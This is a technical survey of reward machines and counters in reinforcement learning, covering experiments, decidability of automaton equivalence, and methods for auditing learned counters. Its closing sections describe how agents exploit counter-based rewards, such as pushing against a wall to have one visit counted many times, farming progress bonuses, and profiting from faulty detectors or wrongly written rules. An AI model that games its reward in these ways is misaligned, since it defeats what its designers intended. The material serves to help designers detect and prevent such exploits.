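Some agents could complete lists twice as long as those in training, but they were all top-1 or top-2 agents, which read only the top one or two symbols on the stack. Such an agent reads the same symbols with eight deliveries left as with four, so it never needed a table entry that training hadn't reached. An agent that read the whole stack would have had no training on lists with more than four places, and this experiment didn't include such an agent.

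With the hierarchical method, the top-2 agent learned faster than the top-1 agent when training on eight deliveries. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that this was because the top-2 agent could plan ahead. If it has to go to a mall and then a clothing store, for example, it can choose a mall near a clothing store. When training on four deliveries, the two agents learned at about the same speed, perhaps because the shorter episodes gave the top-2 agent less practice with its larger table.

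### Showing and hiding the monitor's state

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether showing the agent the automaton's memory helps. They used the version of LetterEnv in which A gives a number N and the agent must then visit B, then C, then D N times. One agent could see the current state of the RML monitor, which is the part of the specification still to be satisfied, and another could not. Both used Q-learning for 1,000 episodes.

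The agent that could see the monitor's state learned to succeed every time, even without its usual extra points for each change in that state. Those points therefore don't explain its success. Without access to the state, the agent didn't learn the task reliably.

However, N was always 1 in this experiment, so neither agent had to count. The agent that could not see the monitor also had no memory of its own. The experiment therefore compares an agent that sees the monitor's state with one that has no information about the past, not with a recurrent policy that might reconstruct that state.

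The agents' exploration settings also differed. The agent with the hidden monitor started by taking 75% of its actions at random, and this share was repeatedly multiplied by 0.999. If this happened once per episode, the agent was still taking about 28% of its actions at random at the end, while the other agent had practically stopped. Visiting a letter out of order fails the task, and Donnelly and colleagues measured success during training, so random moves alone would have caused some failures. They chose these settings because the hidden-monitor agent performed best with them, but part of the gap may still come from exploration.

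For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than a counting reward automaton agent that used ordinary Q-learning, but slower than one that used counterfactual updates. The RML agent earned 10 points for each change in the monitor's state and 100 for success, while the counting automaton gave 1 point for each step forward in the task. The differences in learning speed may therefore reflect the size of the rewards as well as the type of automaton.

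### Waterworld

Varricchione and colleagues compared a policy that reads a pushdown reward machine with a recurrent policy in Waterworld, a continuous environment with moving balls. The agent first has to touch eight balls, numbered 2 to 9, in any order. Each ball disappears when touched, and the machine pushes a symbol onto the stack to record whether the ball's number is even or odd. The agent then has to touch ball 0 if the top symbol is "even" or ball 1 if it is "odd". The machine removes the top symbol after each correct touch, and the task is complete when the stack is empty.

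Three agents were trained with PPO. One could read the top symbol of the machine's stack, one had no memory and no access to the machine, and one had an LSTM but no access to the machine.

| Agent | 17 × 17 map | 20 × 20 map |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the top stack symbol | Learned very quickly | Succeeded consistently from about the 20th training episode |
| Recurrent PPO (LSTM) | Improved considerably, but with very uneven results | Did not learn the task |
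| PPO with neither | Improved only at the end, and did worse than the LSTM agent | Did not learn the task |

The agent with the stack had a large advantage. It could read which ball to touch next from the top symbol, so it only had to learn to steer. The LSTM agent also had to discover that the parities mattered, store them, and recall them in reverse order.

The paper's main text says that the recurrent agent had no access to the machine but doesn't specify which reward the agent received. It was probably the machine's reward, since the machine defines the task and the plots compare all three agents on the same scale. In that case, the experiment compares set-ups (b) and (c) and shows how much reading the stack helps when the reward is the same. If the recurrent agent had a different reward, the cause of the gap would be much less clear.

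Whatever the reward was, the task tests whether an agent can recall eight parities in order, which doesn't involve an open-ended count. Four of the balls have even numbers and four have odd ones, so there are only 70 possible orders, and a finite reward machine with 431 working states could replace the stack. Neither agent was tested with more balls than in training, so the results don't show how either would handle a longer list, although the top-1 agent would at least receive familiar inputs.

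Varricchione and colleagues also tried counterfactual updates in Waterworld with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm. Training didn't finish within their server's time limit, so they reported no results.

### Letting the agent infer the automaton

If the designer can't or won't show the agent the automaton, the agent can try to infer one from its rewards. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (Christoffersen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that collects episodes, fits a small finite automaton to predict which ones earned a reward, and then uses Q-learning on the joined state. The recurrent agent clearly had the same reward, because neither agent received any other information about the task.

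In one task, the agent had to reach the right end of a corridor and then the left end. The other tasks were a fixed sequence of six actions and a trip between two corners of a grid, with and without random disturbances. Over 30 runs of each task, the method needed fewer steps than recurrent PPO, by up to about a factor of ten, and its results varied much less between runs. The agent could learn the best policy even when the learned automaton was incorrect. In one run on the corridor task, the automaton changed state at the fourth square from the left instead of at the end.

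In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) also learned the event detector, from either coordinates or images. They trained their agent and the recurrent agents using A2C with the same settings. Over five runs per task, their agent generally earned more reward during training than the recurrent agents. The gap was largest in tasks with items to avoid, where mistakes brought an immediate penalty. But A2C may have put the recurrent agents at a disadvantage, since in Allchin's experiments a GRU never learned parity with A2C but had some success with PPO.

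Both methods infer a finite automaton, so neither could learn LetterEnv for every N. Christoffersen and colleagues say that a major open problem for their approach is handling goals that no finite automaton can express.

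## Auditing the count

An auditor can prove that the count is right if an automaton keeps it, but mostly has to rely on tests if a neural network does. Those tests cover only the episodes someone thought to run.

### Proving that the counter is right

The automaton for LetterEnv with a "stop" action is small enough to check by hand. Let a be the number of visits to A so far, c the number of visits to C since the automaton entered u₁ (the state it moves to at B), and x the value of the counter. The claim is that x = a − c for as long as the episode lasts. The proof is by induction, which means checking that the equation holds at the start and that no step can break it:

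- **Start:** all three numbers are zero.
- **The agent visits A in u₀:** a and x both go up by 1.
- **The agent reaches B in u₀:** the state changes, but the three numbers don't.
- **The agent visits C in u₁ with x above zero:** c goes up by 1 and x goes down by 1.
- **The agent visits C in u₁ with x at zero:** the episode ends with no reward.
- **Anything else:** the three numbers stay the same.

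The automaton gives a point only if the agent stops in u₁ with x = 0, which implies a = c. Conversely, if the agent stops in u₁ with a = c, then x = 0 and the agent receives the point. The reward is therefore correct for every N.

The proof depends on A turning into B permanently, because if A could reappear after B, a visit to it in u₁ would raise a but not x. The proof also establishes "exactly as often" only from B onward, because c leaves out any visits to C before B.

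Checking the rules one at a time can also catch plain mistakes. In the paper by Bester and colleagues, the reward is 0 in the label on the move from u₀ to u₁ but 1 in the sentence explaining that label. A programmer who followed the sentence would reward the agent for reaching B, before it had made any of the required visits to C.

The proof covers only the rules. The auditor still has to check that the code follows them and that the labelling function reports every visit.

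### Comparing two versions of an automaton

When a designer revises an automaton, an auditor may want to know whether the new version ever gives a different reward from the old one. Computer scientists call this the equivalence problem. Their results concern automata that accept or reject sequences, but they also apply to rewards if each event and its reward are combined into one symbol. "C with reward 0" and "C with reward 1" are then different symbols, and the automaton accepts only sequences in which every reward is correct.

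The standard method for checking whether two finite automata are equivalent is the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which is used in formal verification and compilers, according to *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025). It starts by pairing the two starting states. If one state in a pair accepts and the other doesn't, the automata differ. Otherwise, the algorithm pairs the states that each symbol leads to, skipping pairs it has already matched, until there are no pairs left to check. The running time is almost proportional to the total number of states times the number of symbols, as *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) explains.

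With a counter, the algorithm might never run out of new pairs, because the count can keep growing. Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013), in *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete*, proved that the search can stop anyway. If two deterministic one-counter automata differ, they differ on some sequence whose length is at most a polynomial in the number of states. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time. But the paper doesn't work out the polynomial, so an auditor who has tried every sequence of up to 50 events can't tell from the theorem whether 50 was enough.

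Sénizergues settled a famous open question by finding a method to decide whether two deterministic automata with a stack are equivalent. The proof won the Gödel Prize in 2002 (Jančar, 2010, *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*). The best upper bound known for the running time is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the size of the automata. Nobody knows whether the problem is that hard, and Jančar (2018), in *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars*, calls its complexity "far from clear".

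The treasure maze is an easier case because its machine only adds to the stack on the way out and only removes from it on the way back. For stacks that switch between growing and shrinking a limited number of times, Böhm and colleagues cite a much smaller bound, under which any difference has a short proof that a program can check quickly. If an automaton may choose between transitions, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case (*Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (2024) summarizes these results). The rule about silent moves in pushdown reward machines keeps them deterministic by preventing such choices.

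An auditor may also want to know whether a stricter version of an automaton gives reward only in episodes where the original also does. This inclusion problem is easy for finite automata but undecidable for automata with even one unrestricted counter, as Ibarra, Su and colleagues (2000) note in *Counter Machines*.

The auditor can get around this if a finite automaton can describe the worrying behaviour, such as earning the reward after breaking a decoration. Running that automaton beside the reward automaton gives a combined machine that still has only one counter. Whether this machine accepts at least one input is decidable, so the auditor can check it.

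| Memory of the two deterministic automata | Can a program always tell whether they pay the same? | Can it always tell whether one pays only where the other does? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes, quickly | Yes |
| One counter | Yes, in polynomial time | No |
| One stack | Yes, but perhaps extremely slowly | No |
| Two unrestricted counters | No | No |
| Any number of counters with limited switches between rising and falling | Yes | Yes |

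### What changes with a second counter

Kutrib and Malcher (2022), in *Reversible Computations of One-Way Counter Automata*, proved that no program can confirm every case in which two automata with two counters are equivalent. This is true even if the automata have no silent moves and make only one transition per event. A program can find any difference that exists by trying longer and longer sequences, but if there is none, the search never ends.

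They also proved that no program can always confirm that a two-counter automaton never accepts anything, which for a reward would mean that no agent could ever earn it. Nor can a program always confirm that a finite machine could do the same job.

Two counters are enough to check a record of a computer program's entire run. The record is a list of numbers, each obtained from the one before by a simple rule, such as doubling. An automaton can check one step by counting up while it reads a number and counting down while it reads the next. But the counter is then back at zero, so it can't also compare the number it has just read with the one that follows. A second counter can therefore check every other step.

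For any program, one can therefore build a two-counter automaton that accepts only complete, correct records of the program's runs. Deciding whether the automaton accepts anything means deciding whether the program ever accepts an input, which is undecidable. Two automata with one counter each can split this checking between them, so inclusion is already undecidable with one counter.

None of this rules out the office task, where both counters go up while the agent collects mail and each then comes down once. Ibarra and colleagues proved that equivalence and inclusion are decidable for deterministic automata if each counter switches between rising and falling at most a fixed number of times. If new mail could arrive all day, the counters could switch any number of times, and the guarantee would not apply. A designer who needs a second counter should therefore try to give the task a fixed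 number of phases.

Comparing counters directly can also make it undecidable whether a machine ever halts. Ibarra and colleagues found that equality tests between counters are enough to cause this in machines with three counters that only increase. The Runtime Monitoring Language lets a designer store and compare numbers, and Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about its monitors are decidable.

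An auditor can still prove properties of a particular automaton by hand. In the office task, one counter equals the number of mail items minus the number of coffees made, and the other equals the number of mail items minus the number of deliveries. The proof works as it did for LetterEnv. But somebody has to find the right equations for each automaton and check them again after every revision.

### Checking up to a time limit

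A time limit makes all these questions decidable again, because only finitely many configurations can occur. The auditor's program starts with the two initial configurations, follows every possible event, and compares the rewards at each step until it reaches the limit.

To compare the office automaton with a correct rewrite that uses its counters in the same way, the program has to visit about 5,151 pairs of working configurations for counts up to 100, which takes almost no time. If the rewrite used its counters in an unrelated way, there could be as many as 937 million pairs. The number grows much faster with a stack. In the treasure maze, routes of up to 20 moves can produce about 1.5 trillion different stacks.

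The result also holds only for counts up to the limit. If the designer raises the highest count from 100 to 1,000, the auditor must rerun the check, and each two-counter automaton will have about 100 times as many configurations.

### Auditing the policy separately

A proof about the reward shows what the agent earns points for, but not what it has learned to do. An agent that always stops on its first visit to C earns its point in half of all episodes, even though the reward is correct in every episode. The reward often isn't running after training.

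The policy is easiest to audit in set-up (c), if it reads only whether the counter is zero. A grid of 25 cells, two automaton states and two results of the zero test give 100 combinations, so an auditor can list the action for each. Once B has appeared, the policy is correct for every N if the actions listed for u₁ lead to C from every cell, including C itself, while the counter is above zero, and the action on C at zero is "stop". This assumes that the agent's moves work as intended and that it has enough time.

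If the policy reads the exact count, the list has to include every count that might occur. A recurrent policy's hidden state has far too many possible values to list, so the auditor has to test the policy instead.

### Testing a learned counter at different lengths

The leaky memory cell from earlier shows why success at one length is weak evidence of success at a much longer one. If the cell loses a small fraction ε of its value at each step, then after counting up n steps, it returns to zero about n²ε steps too early on the way down. To get every balanced string of 100 brackets right, it has to handle 50 opening brackets in a row, so ε must be below about 1 in 2,500. For strings of 1,000 brackets, ε must be below about 1 in 250,000. A string ten times as long needs a counter 100 times as precise, and passing the shorter test doesn't show that the network has one. El-Naggar and colleagues'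 LSTMs, for example, were almost perfect at 100 brackets but got no string of 1,000 completely right.

The auditor should therefore test the longest episodes the agent will face in use, preferably with some margin. Length can also mean several things, and a network may cope with one and fail at another:

| What to vary | Example in LetterEnv | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The highest count | N = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | Unequal steps up and down, or a ceiling on the count |
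| The delay | N = 5 with walks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps | A count that leaks while nothing happens |
| The timing | The same N with different routes | An agent that uses the clock instead of counting |
| The number of rises and falls | Several rounds of A's and C's, if the task allows them | Errors that build up between rounds, as in the zigzag tests |
| The number of visits left | Histories with exactly one visit owed, or none | A count that is roughly right but not exact |

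The auditor has to set N directly for these tests, because the coin-flip rule rarely produces a high count. The auditor should also report the results separately for each N, because an average could hide a complete failure at high counts. The values of N shouldn't be too far apart, since most of the language models that Dai and Fan tested went from almost perfect to failing within a narrow range.

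To test the decision to stop, the auditor can feed the policy a recorded history with N visits to A and k visits to C, and check its next action. The policy should stop only when k = N. Testing every N up to 100 and every k from 1 to N requires 5,050 histories for each walking distance. These histories may differ from anything the agent would do itself, so they can't replace ordinary episodes.

If the agent succeeds in 300 independent random episodes of one kind without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on that kind is below 1%. This bound does not apply to longer episodes. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, repeating an episode adds no information, so the auditor should vary the map or the starting cell.

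### Reading the count and editing it

A state probe can show whether the network's activity contains the count. Allchin put all the steps of each episode in either the probe's training data or its test data, so the probe couldn't benefit from having seen other steps of a test episode. Allchin also tested probes on random play, because states are easy to guess when an agent keeps returning to the same few.

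An accurate probe doesn't show that the policy uses the count, and some of Allchin's agents had a readable state but still chose poor actions. A causal edit tests this more directly. The auditor changes the network's activity so that the probe reads a different count, then checks whether the action changes to match. In LetterEnv, an agent with two visits left should stop if the edit sets the count to zero. Allchin compared an edit like this with an equally large change in a random direction, since any large enough disturbance might change the action.

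Edits can mislead too, for instance by producing activity that never occurs in normal use. And a probe trained on counts up to 100 may misread 101, so a wrong reading at a high count may be an error in the probe rather than in the network.

### How much work it takes to explain one learned counter

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, is probably the most detailed account of a learned counter. It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model reads text in chunks of varying length, but it has to track how many characters the current line contains, then work out how much room is left and whether the next word will fit.

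The model's average activity for each character count from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve in about six dimensions, so the model did not store the count as a single number, even though a linear probe predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). When the researchers removed those six dimensions or others like them, the model's predictions became much worse, but only where a line break came next. They also replaced the model's internal count with other values in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

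Attention heads in the first two layers jointly build up the count, and other heads compare it with the width of earlier lines. One of these comparison heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model needs several to distinguish such cases.

The researchers' first attempt with probes made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They eventually found the right ones using a dictionary of 10 million features, and they say their geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time. Even then, the count they found was imprecise, with probes on an early layer typically off by about five characters. They also found unusual character sequences that disrupt the counting and that ordinary length tests could easily miss.

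In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar count in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. The average activity followed a helix, and removing the three dimensions that contained it made the model much worse at breaking lines. They then trained one copy of the model on line breaks and another only to bring its internal count closer to a perfect helix. They tested both on lines of up to 300 characters, twice as long as any in training.

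| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Fit to a perfect helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the shape of the count | 7.3 | 0.93 |

The model with the neatest internal count wasn't the most accurate. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters, so most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the network. An auditor who finds a clean count inside a network therefore can't assume the network's actions will be accurate, even if removing the count makes the network perform much worse.

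Todd and colleagues also cite two other studies from 2026. One found helix-shaped counts in more open-weight models, and the other is about a mechanism that models share across countdown tasks. These studies make it more likely that some of the work on one model will help with the next. But they cover language models that learned from text, and a small agent trained from reward may count completely differently.

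### Extracting an automaton from the network

An auditor can look for an automaton that behaves like the network instead of explaining the mechanism. One way is to group similar hidden states, treat each group as a state of the automaton, and record which event leads from one group to another. Another is to run many event sequences through the network, build the smallest automaton that fits the results, and then search for sequences where the automaton and the network disagree. In related work that Allchin cites, Michalenko and colleagues (2019) compared the hidden states of recurrent networks with the states of the smallest correct automaton.

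Extraction works best when the network was designed for it. Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández could read an automaton directly from their counter network, but an ordinary LSTM lacks the structure that made this possible. An extracted automaton can fit the data and still be wrong, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' corridor task.

A finite automaton can't represent an unlimited count, so it can match a counting network only up to some limit. How its size grows may still be informative. If a network counts correctly in LetterEnv, histories with N up to 10 should produce 21 working states, and histories with N up to 20 should produce 41. If the total stays at 41 when the auditor adds histories with N up to 50, the network probably can't tell the higher counts apart.

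Extracting a one-counter automaton would avoid this limit, and Böhm and colleagues cite polynomial-time algorithms for learning such automata. But the auditor would still have to confirm that the automaton and the network always agree, which for an ordinary network again means testing.

### Running an explicit counter beside the network

If a designer has to rely on a learned counter, the most useful precaution is to run an explicit one beside it and log every disagreement. Donnelly and colleagues connect their monitor to the agent in both directions, which slows down their prototype. An audit log only needs the events and actions to reach the monitor, so the policy can run as before:

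1. Send every event to the explicit counter, but don't show the counter to the policy.
2. After each event, record the explicit count and the network's count. The network's count can come from a probe or, if the agent writes its count down, from its notes.
3. Before each action, check whether the explicit count allows it. Stopping with a visit still owed is an error, for example, and so is going back to C with none owed.
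4. Log wrong counts and wrong actions separately, together with the full history, so that the auditor can replay the episode.
5. Add each of these histories to the length tests, and run them again whenever the policy changes.

For the earlier example of a cell that keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, with five visits owed before a 250-step walk to C, the log would look like this:

| Moment | Explicit counter | Network's count | Log entry |
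|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves B | 5 | 5.0 | None |
| About to step onto C | 5 | 3.9 | Wrong count |
| After the first visit | 4 | 2.9 | Wrong count |
| After the second visit | 3 | 1.9 | Wrong count |
| After the third visit | 2 | 0.9 | Wrong count |
| After the fourth visit | 1 | −0.1 | Wrong count |
| Stops | 1 | −0.1 | Wrong action |

The log records the fault before the agent makes a mistake. With four visits or fewer, the same agent would stop at the right time after the same walk, because its count would still reach zero on the correct visit. Under the coin-flip rule, 15 out of 16 episodes have four visits or fewer, so the agent's success rate would look good even though its count was already drifting.

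If no probe can read the network's count, the log can still record wrong actions. But if the policy also relies on the labelling function's labels, the log can't show a visit that the function missed, because both counts would be wrong in the same way.

The designer could also use the explicit counter to block wrong actions, such as an attempt to stop too early. But a designer who trusts the counter enough to do this could simply give the policy the count as an input.

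## How an agent can exploit a reward that has a counter

An explicit counter prevents the exploits that both Markov proxies allowed. Under the rules for the "stop" version of LetterEnv, an agent earns nothing if it keeps returning to C, or if it stops after its first visit when the task requires five. But the counter guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct. The automaton counts whatever events the labelling function reports, and it gives the wrong reward if its rules describe the wrong task. Designers also often add bonuses for progress, which an agent may be able to collect repeatedly.

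### One visit counted ten times

Suppose the labelling function returns the letter on the agent's cell after every step, C is next to a wall, and a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent can then walk to C once and keep pushing against the wall. After each push, the function returns C again and the counter goes down by one.

Pushing against the wall is faster than doing the task. If N = 10, the nine visits after the first take 18 steps, but nine pushes take nine. With γ = 0.99, when the agent first arrives at C, the final point is worth 0.91 if it pushes and 0.83 if it makes the real visits. The best policy is therefore to push, and the event log will contain ten C's and a correct stop.

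The designer can fix this by reporting C only if the agent was on a different cell before the step. That is harder with a camera, because an agent at the edge of a cell may drift in and out of view. Adding a counter to one of Krug and Neider's symbolic machines would create the same problem, because an agent can satisfy a condition on its coordinates for many steps in a row.

*RM-VLM* uses a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) to label events, and it has examples of both kinds of label. In its grid world, "on a red object" stays true for as long as the agent stands there, so a counter that increased every time the label was true would count steps instead of visits. In its 3D collecting task, "just picked up a red object" is true only on the step of the pickup, and the object then disappears.

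Software can also lose a count by merging repeated events. The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* infers a finite reward machine from recorded episodes. Like earlier methods, it first deletes steps without events and then merges runs of identical labels. Merging is harmless in a task like "get coffee, then go to the office", but it would turn AAABCCC into ABC, removing the number of times each event occurred.

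### Missed events and false alarms

Errors build up even if the agent doesn't try to exploit the detector. If the detector misses each event with probability p, independently of the others, it catches all n events with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Events missed | No misses in 10 events | No misses in 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% |

An explicit counter is therefore also harder to keep reliable as the number of events grows, though less so than a leaky memory cell. To stay as reliable over ten times as many events, the counter's detector has to be about ten times as accurate, whereas the leaky cell had to be 100 times as precise.

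In LetterEnv, a missed visit to A leaves the count one too low and a missed visit to C leaves it one too high, so some errors cancel out. With N = 50 and 1% of events missed, an agent that stops when the counter reaches zero has made the right number of visits in about 46% of episodes, while the detector misses nothing in 37% of episodes.

The 3% row is realistic. In the 3D collecting task, the vision-language model missed 3.0% of pickup events, and a small network trained on its labels missed 1.2%. Both had an accuracy that rounded to 100%, because each type of event happened on only about 1% of steps and both were nearly always right about the other steps. A designer who needs a count should therefore check the share of events the detector misses rather than its overall accuracy.

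False alarms are a separate problem because they can happen at any step, not just when there is an event to detect. *Robust Reward Machine Learning* gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 cells have coffee, so when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is present is 65%.

Some events are much harder to recognize than others. In a robot scene from *RM-VLM*, the vision-language model was right 99.3% of the time about whether a cube was in a drawer, but only 59% of the time about whether a window was fully open. That is worse than always answering "no" to the window question, which would have been right 64% of the time.

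*RM-VLM* also directly tests how label errors affect a task. An agent in the grid world had to visit six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green. The researchers randomly flipped a fixed share of the correct labels. They compared a policy that treated every label as correct with one that received a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the reward machine.

| Labels flipped | Episodes in which taking labels at face value gave the wrong machine state | Success, labels at face value | Success with a belief |
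|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

If each episode has about 30 labels on which an error matters, the compounding formula predicts 14%, 45% and 79%, which roughly fits the second column. The task involves only six visits, but the detector produces five labels at every step, and a false alarm on any of them can do damage.

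The belief helped mainly because it used facts about the world. For example, every object in the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. A simpler belief that ignored such facts failed completely once 2% of the labels were wrong. LetterEnv has fewer such facts, because another visit to A is always plausible until B appears. It would help to use the fact that the agent can't visit A twice without leaving it in between.

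### Agents that relied on a faulty detector

The compounding formula assumes that errors are independent, but a detector that mistakes a rock for gold will probably repeat the mistake on the same rock. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how such repeated errors affect trained agents. It extends a workshop version, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

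In one of its tasks, a robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. It has only an estimate, for each cell, of the probability that the cell contains gold. The researchers compared three ways of using such estimates:

- **Treat anything likely as certain.** One cell had an estimate of 60% but actually contained pyrite. The robot typically dug there and went straight to the depot.
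- **Treat every look as new evidence.** Digging once in a cell with an estimate of 30% gives a belief of 30% that the robot has gold. Digging twice raises it to 51% and ten times to 97%, although the cell either has gold or doesn't. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.
- **Take repeated looks into account.** A second dig in the same cell doesn't change the belief. This robot dug in several different cells, which really did improve its chances.

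The first two methods also caused problems in other tasks. With the first, an agent drove through a traffic light in reverse, because it couldn't see the light while reversing and red was the less likely colour. With the second, a cleaning agent stayed outside the kitchen. Each of three chores had a one-third chance of already being done, and the agent treated every step as a new one-third chance that the chore was done. After ten steps, it would have been 98% sure that each chore was done, without having looked.

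These agents were misled, but they did not gain reward by fooling the detector, because Li and colleagues trained them with the true rewards. A robot that delivered pyrite earned nothing for it. In a simulated robot-car task, training with true rewards reduced the errors. The detector was least certain when the car was at the edge of a pillar's range, so the car could learn to drive closer.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses a reward that depends on how much the estimated probability of having finished the task has increased. Because this estimate can be wrong, an agent could earn reward by waiting where the detector sometimes reports the final event. In the coffee example, three readings from the same cell raise the estimated probability that the agent has coffee from 65% to 96%.

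The paper reports that this had little practical effect in its experiments. But in one test with three noisy sensors, agents using a correct, handwritten machine did worse than agents using one the program had learned. With the handwritten machine, a small probability that the task was finished was added at every step, and the total could end the episode too early.

Errors in estimating events might affect a counter more than a finite machine. Suppose the counter adds the estimated probability of each event, and a robot digs ten times in a cell where the estimated chance of success is 30%. The counter then reads 3, but the true number of successful digs is either 0 or 10, because digs in that cell either all succeed or all fail.

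Correlated errors cluster together, so more episodes are error-free than the compounding formula predicts. But these errors are also predictable, so an agent can learn where to find them. A designer who trains in simulation can avoid this problem by calculating the reward from the simulator's true events and using the camera only for the agent's observations.

### Paying for progress

A reward that comes only at the end of a long episode is hard to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. An agent can exploit an obvious one, a bonus each time a counter changes. For example, if the counter records how many items a robot is carrying and every change earns one point, the robot can earn 100 points by picking up an item and putting it back in the same place 50 times.

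Donnelly and colleagues gave a bonus of this kind, 10 points for each change in the monitor's state. The agent couldn't exploit it in their experiment, because the environment chose N and any letter out of order ended the episode. But in their formula for visiting A any number of times and then B equally often, the agent chooses the number. Before discounting, one visit to each would earn 120 points, including the 100 for success, and 20 visits to each would earn 500. Both episodes satisfy the specification, but the bonus gives the agent a reason to make as many visits as it can.

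Donnelly and colleagues describe their bonus as an automated form of reward shaping and cite the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. However, the theorem in that paper covers only shaping rewards of a particular form. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for each state, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at every step. The theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is.

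With a counter, the state is the joined state (s, u, x), where x is the counter's value, so Φ can depend on x. The shaping rewards over an episode of T steps then add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(t + 1) − Φ(t)] = γᵀΦ(T) − Φ(0),

where Φ(t) is the potential after t steps. Everything in between cancels. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(0), which is the same for every policy from a given starting state. The shaping therefore can't make one policy better than another.

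For the robot, let Φ be the number of items it is carrying. Without discounting, picking up an item earns one point and putting it down loses one, so 50 rounds of this earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, picking up an item earns 0.99 and putting it down loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so discounting it to the start of the round reduces it to 0.99, and the two still cancel.

In LetterEnv, the designer might want to reward each correct visit to C. *Robust Reward Machine Learning* uses a potential equal to the number of machine states minus the distance to the goal. A counter has no fixed number of states, but any constant will do instead. Let Φ be 0 before B appears, 10 − x afterwards, and 0 once the episode is over. With N = 3 and no discounting, the agent receives:

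| Event | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches B | 7 | +7 |
| First visit to C | 8 | +1 |
| Second visit to C | 9 | +1 |
| Third visit to C | 10 | +1 |
| Stops | 0 | −10 |

These shaping rewards add up to zero, and the agent also earns the usual point for stopping correctly. If it stops after the first visit to C, it loses 8 points instead of 10. The shaping rewards again add up to zero, but the agent doesn't earn the point.

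The last row is easy to forget. If the code doesn't return the potential to zero when the agent stops or runs out of time, the agent keeps its remaining potential. The carrying robot could then earn ten points by picking up ten items and holding them until the episode ends.

The cancellation doesn't depend on why the counter changed, so false events can't earn the agent extra shaping reward overall. The agent can still earn the main reward from them, as the agent that pushes against the wall does.

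The theorem also concerns only which policy is best, not whether training finds it. On the coffee task in *Robust Reward Machine Learning*, agents with shaping learned faster and ended with slightly higher returns. *RM-VLM* reports that a potential based on the machine's states sped up learning. Adding the vision-language model's progress estimates sometimes helped further early in training, but on one task errors in those estimates hurt the final result.

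### A wrong rule that works perfectly

An agent can also earn the full reward for the wrong behaviour because the designer wrote the wrong rule. An agent trained on the reversed threshold formula from Donnelly and colleagues, which swaps C and D, could score 100% on the monitor while getting every episode wrong. The proxy that rewards stopping on C, by comparison, leads to the correct behaviour in half of all episodes.

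So an explicit specification can produce worse behaviour than a crude proxy. But a person who reads the formula can correct it by swapping two letters, while no similar edit can correct the proxy, because no Markov reward expresses the task.

Some errors are harder to notice because they have no effect in the original task. In Donnelly and colleagues' task where A gives a number N, the agent has to visit D exactly N times. However, their formula ends in "all", which accepts anything after the Nth visit, so it describes "at least N visits". This is harmless in their experiment because the episode ends on the Nth visit. If a designer reused the formula in a task with a "stop" action, an agent that made 12 visits instead of 10 would still receive the reward. The agent would have no reason to make extra visits, but training would do little to correct it if it overcounted.

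A reward machine inferred from examples can have a similar fault. *Robust Reward Machine Learning* describes an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. The simplest reward machine that fits every recorded episode rewards the agent for reaching the office without requiring coffee. If somebody later opened another door, the agent could skip the coffee and still earn the reward.

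*RM-VLM* provides some figures on how often a language model makes mistakes when it writes a reward machine. The researchers compared the machines that Gemma-4-31B wrote for 12 tasks, ten times each, with machines written by experts:

| Method | Machines equivalent to the expert's |
|---|---|
| Model receives the list of events and writes a machine for each part of the task | 120 of 120 |
| Model receives the list of events and writes one machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |
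| Model chooses the events itself and writes a machine for each part | 114 of 120 |

The six failures in the last row were malformed machines, such as ones with conflicting transitions, which a program can detect. All the machines were finite, so the results don't show how often a model would get a counter's rules wrong.

### Whether richer reward languages reduce exploits

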